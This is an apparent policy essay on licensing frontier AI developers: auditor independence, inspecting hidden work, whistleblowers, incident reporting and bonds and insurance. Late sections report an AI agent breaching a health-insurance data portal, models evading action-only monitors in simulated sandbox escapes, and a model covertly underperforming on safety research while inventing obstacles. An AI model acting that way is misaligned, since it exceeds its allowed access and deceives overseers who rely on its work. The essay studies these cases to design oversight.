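The 2007 foot-and-mouth leak at Pirbright was a different kind of failure because the check that mattered was easy. After the outbreak, investigators found cracked pipes, tree roots and unsealed manholes in the drains between the vaccine company, the institute and the treatment plant. They didn't need to know more about the virus than the scientists did. People on the site had known for years that the drains were in poor condition.

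Official reviews of the leak therefore examined the regulator as well as the pipes. The ministry that licensed the site was also the institute's customer, which made it an obvious source of money for repairs. If an inspector demanded new drains, the inspector's own employer could have had to pay for them. HSE, which had no such stake, took over the inspections in 2008.

The United States had already dealt with this conflict in nuclear power. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated them. Congress then gave the regulatory work to the newly created NRC.

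### Who chooses the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a company pays its own inspector. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. From 2009 to 2011, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues left this arrangement in place for some factories. For others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.

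Auditors under the old arrangement reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things together, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. It also dealt with a quantity that a second team could measure, but when an AI auditor decides that a safety argument is sound, a second auditor can only give another opinion.

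This makes one common safeguard, a ban on tying evaluators' pay to their results, look weak. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The old fees in Gujarat weren't formally contingent on the results either. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client even when its current contract doesn't tie payment to results.

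### The AI designs compared

The proposals differ most in who chooses the inspector. The table uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which has the most detailed public summary. Trahan's later version also relies on independent verification organizations.

| Design | Who inspects | Who pays | What they may see | Whom they tell | What protects their independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1 | Evaluators assigned by the state | The sponsor's summary names no payer | The company from inside, continuously | The state, which could issue emergency orders | The company doesn't choose them |
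| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Presumably taxpayers | Models before internal use and before release | The Commerce Department, which could block a model | They work for the government |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A licensed organization that the developer retains | The developer | Unredacted records and assessments, at any time | The Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Federal license, ban on false statements, yearly GAO report |
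| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover payment | Models before release | The regulator that approves releases | The sponsor wants "truly independent" monitors |
| SI Force accord | An auditor that the company hires | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | The company; the accord is voluntary | A board committee that should review compliance |

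According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER bill's very large tier covers developers with gross revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured over the past three years. Each would hire its own verification organization. Inspectors would have excellent access, but letting companies choose them is a poor arrangement. A company could look for an organization with a reputation for being easy to work with, and the organization would know that it could lose one of a handful of possible clients. GAO would report to Congress every year on how independent these organizations are, but only after any bad audits had already happened.

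OpenAI has endorsed the bill's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support may make that requirement easier to pass. Legislators could keep almost everything in this part of the bill and let the regulator assign the reviewing organizations instead.

Senator Schiff's bill would rely on the same kind of organization but give it more power, since a developer would need approval before release. An unfavorable report would therefore hurt the developer more, which would increase the pressure on whoever writes it. Schiff has called for monitors who can evaluate risks and report them, which would at least prevent a company from hiding what they find.

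**AB 1 and SAFE.** The state-assigned evaluators in AB 1 are closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. They would work at developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, a much lower threshold than FRONTIER's. California has begun to build a pool of evaluators. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Governor Newsom signed two laws in September, one setting standards for verification organizations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and SB 27 carry out the recommendations of the Newsom administration's November report.

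SAFE would go further and make the evaluators part of the federal government. This would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but the evaluators' superiors may have their own reasons to want a model released quickly or held back.

Evaluators want minimum rules in place before they start work inside AI companies. On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter setting out conditions for outside organizations working inside leading AI companies, according to International Business Times' *More Than 100 AI Experts Sign a Letter* (2026). By early October the letter had more than 200 signatures, including one from a former OpenAI whistleblower, as Johnson reports.

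SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the White House's SI Force. Each company promised to set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

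Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the deadline just by signing a contract. An auditor who starts on time may also have no standards to audit against for a month, because the companies don't have to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place until January 31, 2027. The companies have promised only to "aim" for a committee of each company's board to meet by the same date to review compliance.

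The accord is still useful as a trial. By spring, six companies should have some experience with an outside auditor, and legislators could ask each auditor what it requested and what the company refused. But like the old system in Gujarat, the accord lacks a second team to repeat the measurements.

### The government's own experts

A licensing authority needs people who can tell a good report from a bad one, no matter who does the daily inspections. In the United States, that job would probably fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

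The US center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is filling in. The center has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

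If the center spent its whole budget on salaries at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, just under $200,000 a year, it could employ about 50 people and would have nothing left for computing. Leading AI companies commonly offer researchers $300,000 or more, not counting shares. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends the center's annual budget in a little more than two hours.

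The UK AI Security Institute is better funded and staffed. It has a budget of roughly $80 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but much less than the companies pay. It has tested many leading models before release, but only with the developers' consent.

Money is the easier part to fix. Suppose that a regulator placed 12 evaluators in each of six companies, and that each evaluator cost $500,000 a year including support. The total would be

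12 × 6 × $500,000 = $36 million,

more than three times the American center's budget but about eight hours of Anthropic's spending. A fee like the NRC's could cover it without any company noticing much.

Keeping people is harder, because the companies can always offer more. Michael Chen and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both worked on Ziosi's report. Chen has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and Cuéllar has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and coauthored the proposal to regulate AI companies as entities, has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and some movement helps each side understand the other. But an evaluator hoping for a job offer has a conflict of interest, even if a public fund pays the evaluator's salary. A waiting period of a year or two before evaluators may join a company they have inspected would reduce the conflict but make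 recruitment harder.

The center's independence is also in doubt. According to the Associated Press, the administration recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings. Others think that being close to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs.

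The critics seem to have the better argument. The White House wants American companies to lead in AI and also oversees the accord on their safety. Congress ended this combination of roles for nuclear power in 1975, and Britain ended it at Pirbright. An AI licensing authority could still brief the president every week, but its test results should go to Congress at the same time, so that nobody can quietly change them.

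### When nobody can judge the model

The difficulty so far has been getting knowledge out of a company, or hiring people who can understand it. For some models, the company may not have the knowledge either, so paying inspectors more wouldn't help them get it. OpenAI's reliance on containment during research is an example.

Drug law suggests one way they can. A company must show that its drug is safe and effective before selling it, so the FDA can refuse a drug without proving that it is dangerous. A regulator that places the burden of proof on the applicant can therefore know less than the company and still make a defensible decision. Applied to AI, the rule also gives companies a reason to fund research that makes their models easier to understand. The idea has support in both parties. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that companies should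 be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

This is a good but limited reply to the claim that ignorance makes licensing impossible. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is too weak, but somebody still has to notice that it is weak. An argument for a model's safety may be hundreds of pages long, and the company's AI may have written most of it. The regulator needs enough expertise to find any unsupported step. It could also pay a separate team to argue against the license. This costs less than building a complete case of its own, because the team needs to find only one serious gap.

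If no applicant could meet the standard, the law would amount to a ban on that class of models. Legislators may want that, but they should decide it openly. Otherwise officials would face great pressure to approve models on thin evidence, especially after a company had spent billions of dollars on training.

A loose standard has the opposite problem. Under the July version of FRONTIER, verification organizations would judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $1 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the probability of that catastrophe is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. If it is one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. No existing test can show which estimate is closer to the truth, so whoever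 supplies the estimate, usually the company, would effectively make the decision.

The burden of proof works better when it applies to narrower claims that an outsider can check. A regulator could require a company to prove that a model has no live internet access during training, that the company can stop every running copy within a minute, and that its monitoring catches nearly all the violations that evaluators plant. This wouldn't prove that the model is safe, but it would limit how much depends on that judgment, which nobody can make. The license could give the model more freedom as the company proves more.

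Some of these narrower checks are becoming less dependable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor, either a person or another AI, can read it for signs of trouble. This has greatly helped outsiders, who can follow text more easily than billions of connection strengths. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, newer models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

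These experiments show that a monitor that worked on last year's model may not work on the next one. The models were following instructions, so the results don't show that they hide anything on their own initiative. Even so, a license that relies on monitoring should require a new test of the monitor for every model, using planted violations that the company doesn't know about in advance. If the monitor catches a smaller share of them than the figure in the company's safety case, the model should lose access to the internet and internal systems until the company has a method that works.

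## What if the company hides the work?

A random sample of training jobs is useful only if the company has listed all its jobs. If it hides a cluster of chips or leaves its worst test result out of a safety case, inspectors may find nothing wrong with the work it declares.

### Secrecy and concealment

Most secrecy at an AI company is legitimate. Training methods are trade secrets, a description of how the company guards its model weights would help thieves, and some work for military or intelligence agencies is classified. A company can keep all of this from the public and its competitors and still show it to an inspector bound by confidentiality. Concealment means withholding something from people legally entitled to see it, or misleading them about whether it exists.

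A license can separate legitimate secrecy from hidden work by requiring the company to declare every activity, even if the details stay secret. For a classified project, the company could declare the building, the number of chips and the agency responsible. An inspector with a security clearance could examine the rest.

### What leaves a trace

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) finds that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. Few researchers can advance the frontier, so a secret project might struggle to recruit them without anyone noticing. Other kinds of work leave little or no evidence for outsiders to find.

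| What a company might hide | Records outside the company | What those records miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and customs records | Smuggled chips |
| Electricity use | Utility meters, heat visible from above | Whether the chips are training a model or forecasting the weather |
| Buildings | Planning permits, satellite images | What happens inside |
| Rented computing power | The cloud company's bills | Work split among several providers |
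| Staff | Job moves, papers that stop appearing | What the staff are working on |
| A better algorithm | Usually none | Nearly everything |
| How staff use an internal model | Usually none | Nearly everything |
| A test result left out of a report | None, apart from the people who saw it | Nearly everything |

A halt in publishing can be a clue that work is being hidden. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American atomic bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. This clue would be less useful now, since AI companies already publish little about their best methods.

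Software can also look for training runs in power and network data. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested them against a company that disguises its work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs are undeclared training runs, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 95 of the hidden runs and 495 of the other jobs, so only about 16% of its alarms would be correct. The inspector would still have only 590 jobs to check instead of 10,000.

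### Inspecting secret weapons sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board shows that outsiders can inspect highly secret work. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), it has about 110 staff for roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, with resident inspectors at five. Its experts hold security clearances, and the law requires the department to give them "prompt and unfettered access". The Board publishes its inspectors' weekly reports online, even those from the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons.

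The Board can find hazards that the department's contractors missed. In January 2024 it objected that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analyzed some possible accidents in moving radioactive material around the site, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff.

But the Board can't write rules, impose fines or stop work. When it makes a formal recommendation, the Secretary of Energy has 45 days to respond and may reject all or part of it, according to the Board's website. If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, the Secretary must send the Board a plan within 90 days. The Board's influence therefore depends on publicity, Congress and the quality of its arguments.

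The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's record at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina shows how little recommendations can achieve. The Board recommended that the Department of Energy better protect workers at the site's tritium facilities against fires, explosions and other accidents. The department rejected the recommendation in September 2019 (Leone, 2019, *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*). In 2023 the Board asked for yearly progress reports instead, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

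The Board is also short of members. It should have five and needs three for a quorum. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that Patricia Lee was the only member left that October. The Spokesman-Review wrote that the Board would lose its power to make recommendations by January unless it got new members. Board officials told GAO (2025) that the department might also take the Board's technical letters less seriously.

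Then the department began refusing access. In a July letter to Congress, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". The department had barred the Board's staff from a regular safety call they had long attended. It also withheld schedules of hazardous experiments in Nevada and blacked out parts of other reports. The Board could not review the electrical testers that the Texas plant relies on to protect nuclear explosives from stray current. The Secretary had not answered the Board's April letter about the refusals. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in late November.

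The department had cooperated for most of three decades, which shows that cleared inspectors can work at secret sites. The problem was that the law gave the Board a right of access but no quick way to enforce it. An AI license could attach a consequence to refusal. For example, a company that did not grant a request within five working days would have to suspend the activity in question, but could appeal to a judge cleared to see the disputed material.

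Several times the department refused because the material was internal or because officials had not yet made a decision. An AI company could say the same about almost any research in progress. Employees may write less frankly if an inspector reads their drafts. The license could reduce this problem by barring inspectors from publishing drafts, but inspectors still need to see plans before a training run starts.

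### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad about twice a year and checked that the declared nuclear material was still there. It was, but Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at the same center.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much broader powers uncovered the program. Iraq had put no security fence around one enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, and had buried its power cables, so the site did not look important from above. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away.

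The earlier inspections had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. The agency could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere but had never used this power to look for a hidden site. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can choose to sign. The protocol added several things:

- Countries declare related activities even if no nuclear material is involved, including research, uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment parts and trade in special equipment. They also describe every building on a nuclear site.
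- Inspectors can visit places outside the usual inspection points, generally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice.
- Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cloths and send the dust to a laboratory, which can detect tiny particles of enriched uranium.
- Under "managed access", a country can protect commercial secrets and sensitive designs, for example by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

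More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. It gives inspectors a much better chance of finding hidden work, but a country can refuse to join or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021. Inspectors still depend on tips. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had told the agency about it.

Most of the protocol would transfer well to AI. A developer could declare its chip purchases, cloud contracts, data centers and research projects as well as its large training runs, and inspectors could check any of them at short notice. Managed access would let the company show inspectors how many chips it used without revealing the details of an algorithm.

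Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium dust, which a factory can rarely clean up fully. AI development leaves no good equivalent, because a company can erase its logs entirely. AI inspectors should therefore rely as much as possible on records kept by others, such as utilities or cloud providers.

### Registers and monthly reports

A government could keep a register of advanced chips from manufacture to destruction. Ansari thinks this would be feasible fairly soon, because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips with features below 14 nanometers in 2023. The register could include a location check, in which a trusted computer sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of that computer. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running such a system for several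 years would cost under $1 million. A smuggled chip might never answer, but the register would show that it was missing.

Registering chips would not reveal how a company used them. The monthly reports under California's SB 27 would fill part of this gap. According to Lifland and colleagues, they would cover the use of computing power, the abilities of the developers' models, and employee surveys on how much AI speeds up the work. The surveys are a good idea because management would have to mislead or pressure many people to change the result.

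Independent verification of the reports does not begin until October 2028, and until then the regulator could not audit them itself either. If reporting starts at the same time as the compute cap, developers could publish 18 reports before anyone has to check one. The bill should at least require companies to preserve the underlying records from the first day, so that auditors could later check the early reports too.

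A company might be able to hide work by relabeling it, without building a secret data center. The bill would count only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP toward the $1 billion that makes a developer subject to the cap, and Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could exploit this to avoid the cap. An auditor would need to examine the work itself, since the chips and the electricity bill would look the same whatever the label.

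Meters built into the chips could eventually count operations without relying on the company. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. If work began now, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. For the next several years, a licensing authority will have to rely mostly on bills, registers, visits and people.

### Employees who know

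For a hidden test result, an employee may be the only source. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%,

but if only five know, it is about 10%. A secret data center needs builders, electricians and accountants, while leaving a paragraph out of a safety case may take only two or three people. Whistleblower protection matters most in the second case, because it raises the chance that each of them will speak.

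A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 describes protections for employees who report certain risks or violations. The final law gives its special protection only to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An accountant who noticed an undeclared cloud contract would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected lawbreaking. A license should protect anyone who works on the licensed activity, including contractors. The same analysis notes that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which makes employees an even more important source of information.

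Companies can discourage employees from reporting hidden work. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and said it would not enforce these terms. A license could invalidate any contract that restricts reports to the regulator and give employees a way to contact an inspector without using the company's computers.

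### Incidents that officials hear about late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

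The delay doesn't prove that OpenAI deliberately hid the breach, because companies can take a long time to find an incident in their logs and work out whom it affected. But a regulator can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard of, and by September OpenAI had released a new generation of models.

Shorter reporting deadlines would help only partly. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, SB 53 usually gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. AB 1 would make 24 hours the general rule. These deadlines depend on the company discovering the incident, so a company that searches its logs less carefully has less to report. A license should also require regular searches and a record of when each incident happened, when the company found it and when it told someone. Long gaps between incidents and their discovery would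 show that the company's monitoring was poor.

California's incident reports go to a state office, so they are little use to a hospital or government in another country. The license should require the developer to warn the owner of any system its models break into. Owners can also report breaches themselves, which gives the regulator a second source that the developer doesn't control. The regulator has no such source for incidents inside the developer's own network. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others says California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

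### When the developer is misled too

A company can also report something false because its own model misled it. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

OpenAI tested the model on matched coding tasks described in different ways. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as making AI more capable, but about 10% when it was described as safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and the company has not found the exact cause.

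If OpenAI had used this model to look for weaknesses in a safeguard and the model had found few, the company could have told a regulator in good faith that the safeguard was strong. A ban on false statements wouldn't have helped, because nobody at the company would have known the statement was false, and employees would have had nothing to report.

The matched test is a better safeguard. A regulator could require one whenever a safety case relies on work by AI, and ask to see the raw results. Testers would need about 490 independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 16% and 10% at the usual level of statistical significance. With 50 items each, they would usually miss the gap.

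OpenAI's disclosure is also evidence against treating every developer as a likely cheat, because the company found an embarrassing problem and published it voluntarily. If regulators punished license holders for such findings, companies would be discouraged from looking for them, so regulators should mainly penalize companies for withholding results.

### How much do repeated visits help?

If each visit has probability p of finding a violation, and the visits are independent, then n visits find it at least once with probability

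1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each visit has a 10% chance of finding the violation, twelve visits find it with probability 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. Even weak inspections therefore look useful if they happen every month.

But visits to the same company are not independent. A company that fools the first inspector with a false list of data centers will probably fool the second with the same list. Suppose that half of the companies with a violation hide it badly, so that each visit has a 20% chance of finding it, and the other half hide it so well that visits never do. The average chance for a single visit is still 10%, but the results of repeated visits are much worse:

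| Visits | Chance of finding it if visits are independent | Chance if half the companies hide it perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 30% |
| 12 | 72% | 47% |
| 24 | 92% | 50% |

The extra visits mostly catch careless companies, and no number of visits raises the chance of catching a violation above 50%. If a company is in violation but passes twelve visits, there is a 94% chance that it is one the visits can't catch. The effect is smaller when some companies are just better at hiding than others, but it still lowers the chance of detection. If the average chance per visit is 10%, twelve visits therefore have at most a 72% chance of catching a violation.

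A different kind of evidence is more useful than repeating the same visit. Another twelve visits would raise the chance of finding the violation only from 47% to 50%. Adding an employee's tip or a cloud company's records to the first twelve visits would raise it to 63%, if that source had a 30% chance of exposing the violation however well the company hid it from visitors. Inspectors can also vary their visits by changing the team, arriving unannounced and choosing a different building or set of records each time.

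Detection also has to come in time. If inspectors visit monthly and each visit has an independent 10% chance of finding the hidden work, they take ten months on average to find it. Their chance of finding it within a year is 72%. If a finding is useful only in the first six months, because after that the company will have built and copied the model, the chance of a useful finding is 47%.

Gan uses a continuous version of the formula for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. If inspectors would find a secret restart at an average rate of m times a month, and a finding is useful for w months, the chance of a timely finding is

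1 − e^(−mw).

In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught loses most of what it hoped to gain. But a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for. A similar detection rate could deter a company if the penalty were large enough, but it can't be relied on to deter one that is reckless or badly mistaken about its chances.

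### Would licensing drive the work abroad or underground?

Critics of licensing can argue that it will lead more companies to hide their work. A company could train its models in a country without a licensing law, or divide the work among clusters too small for anyone to notice. The government would then know less than it did before licensing.

The best reply is that frontier training is too big to hide easily. Barnett puts the number of chips that a frontier model may need at 10,000 to 100,000. With 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

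10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about a month. The cluster would draw around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. With 1,000 chips, it would draw only about as much as a large office building, but the run would take almost eight years.

This reply will weaken with time. At Epoch AI's best-guess rate of efficiency gains, a year from now the small cluster could train an equally capable model in less than ten months. Companies are also learning to train one model across distant clusters. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the frontier, but a register that excludes small clusters would miss a larger training run of this kind.

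Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could also look for the traffic that distributed training produces, although a skilled operator might disguise it. All of these measures would affect more ordinary computing, so a government would have to accept more intrusion or more risk each year.

The size argument also applies only to training. According to Barnett, a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on just a few. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Outsiders could not confirm that a company had deleted every copy of a banned model. This is a strong reason to put a hold point before training, when there is still something large to inspect.

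Moving abroad is difficult because a company needs chips, a lot of electricity and researchers willing to move. A licensing country could restrict chip exports and refuse to let unlicensed models into its market. Neither measure would stop a company that kept its model for internal use in a friendly country with plenty of electricity. Barnett warns that researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate with inspectors, and that governments may not let foreigners into military data centers.

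So the objection is strongest against a single country's license with strict conditions and weak inspections. Such a license would burden the companies that declare their work and miss those that don't. Countries that host many large data centers could reduce this problem by sharing their registers, even before they agree on what a license should require. If a shipment of 20,000 chips left one register without appearing in another, inspectors would have a place to start looking.

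## What can bonds and insurance add?

With bonds and insurance, someone commits money before anything goes wrong. This helps ensure that the owner of an undeclared data center faces a meaningful penalty if inspectors find it, and that people harmed by the owner's models can be compensated. Bonds and insurance may also add private oversight, since an insurer or guarantor loses money when the company is careless.

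### Four instruments

A cleanup bond pays for restoring a site if the operator abandons it. A compliance bond is money that the licensee forfeits for breaking a stated duty, even if nobody gets hurt. Compulsory liability insurance pays people harmed in an accident, up to a limit. Members of an industry pool share the cost of an accident at any one of them.

| Instrument | What triggers payment | Whose money | Example in the United States |
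|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup bond | The operator leaves the site unrestored | The operator's or a guarantor's | $1.125 million for some users of radioactive material |
| Compliance bond | The licensee breaks a rule | The licensee's or a guarantor's | Twice the duty on goods imported temporarily |
| Compulsory liability insurance | An accident harms other people | The insurer's | Up to $500 million for a rocket launch |
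| Industry pool | An accident costs more than the operator's own insurance | Every member's | About $166 million per nuclear reactor |

The NRC requires many users of radioactive material to set aside money for cleanup. A laboratory with a moderate amount of long-lived, unsealed material can set aside a standard sum of $225,000 or $1.125 million, depending on the quantity. A larger user must estimate the cost of dismantling its own site and revise the estimate at least every three years. For tritium, the larger category starts at 100 curies, about a hundredth of a gram, so a fusion plant with millions of curies would far exceed the threshold.

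The NRC's 2026 fusion proposal leaves these requirements unchanged. The agency argues that they already depend on how much radioactive material remains at the end of a facility's life, and that each company can choose a financial instrument to suit its business, such as a trust fund or a bank's letter of credit. But nobody has dismantled a commercial fusion plant, so the first estimates will be guesses.

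Coal mining shows that bonds can fall short of the costs they are meant to cover. Since 1977, US federal law has required mining companies to post a bond large enough for the regulator to finish restoring the land if the company doesn't. The regulator can return 60% of the bond once the company has filled and reshaped the pit, but must keep some of the rest until plants have been growing for at least five years. In 2021 the environmental group Appalachian Voices estimated that the outstanding restoration in seven eastern states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, compared with about $3.8 billion in bonds. Some states had also accepted "self-bonds", which are only a company's promise to pay. Alpha Natural Resources had $411 million of these in Wyoming when it went bankrupt in 2015, and the state initially settled for a priority claim to $61 million.

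A compliance bond doesn't require an estimate of damage. For example, a company that brings a $1 million machine into the United States can avoid a 10% tariff by promising to take it out, normally within a year. The company posts a bond for twice the duty, or $200,000, and forfeits the bond if the machine stays. Customs officers can easily check whether the machine has left.

Companies that launch rockets must insure against harm to the public. The FAA bases the amount for each license on the largest loss it can reasonably expect, ignoring events with a probability below one in ten million, and the law caps it at $500 million. An AI regulator would have to choose a figure with much less evidence.

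The best-known industry pool covers American nuclear power plants under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors owe up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this second layer comes to nearly $16 billion. (*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, gives about $13 billion, which matches the amount before an inflation adjustment in 2023.) If an accident cost $3 billion, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay the rest:

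$2.5 billion / 95 ≈ $26 million per reactor, spread over two years.

The act doesn't guarantee full compensation. If damages exceeded the pool, Congress would decide what else to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the system with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market. In its only serious American test, Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the second layer has never been used.

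### When a company can't pay

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analyzed "judgment-proof" companies, which own too little to pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose that an AI accident would do $100 billion of harm, the developer has assets of $20 billion, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth

(0.02 − 0.01) × $100 billion = $1 billion a year

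to society. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so it saves only

(0.02 − 0.01) × $20 billion = $0.2 billion a year.

If the precaution costs $500 million a year, the company does better without it, even if the courts would hold it fully liable.

Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without limit but required it to have only 120 billion yen of cover for the site. Compensation after the 2011 accident has passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much. The company survived because the government financed it and took a controlling stake.

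A $20 billion bond drawn from the developer's own assets wouldn't change the calculation, because the company would still have $20 billion at stake. But the bond would keep that money available to compensate victims. Without it, the company could pay out $15 billion to shareholders before the accident, leaving $5 billion for the victims.

A guarantor can strengthen the company's incentive to take precautions. If the company bears $20 billion of a loss and an insurer covers the other $80 billion, a precaution that saves the company $0.2 billion a year saves the insurer $0.8 billion. If the insurer can see the precaution and cuts the premium by $0.8 billion, the company saves the full $1 billion. If the premium is the same either way, the company saves only $0.2 billion, or nothing if the policy also covers its own $20 billion. This is moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when someone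 else pays, and an insurer can limit it only by inspecting.

Surety companies, which guarantee many cleanup bonds, have less reason to inspect. A surety that pays out can claim the money back from the bonded company, so it cares mainly about whether that company will stay solvent.

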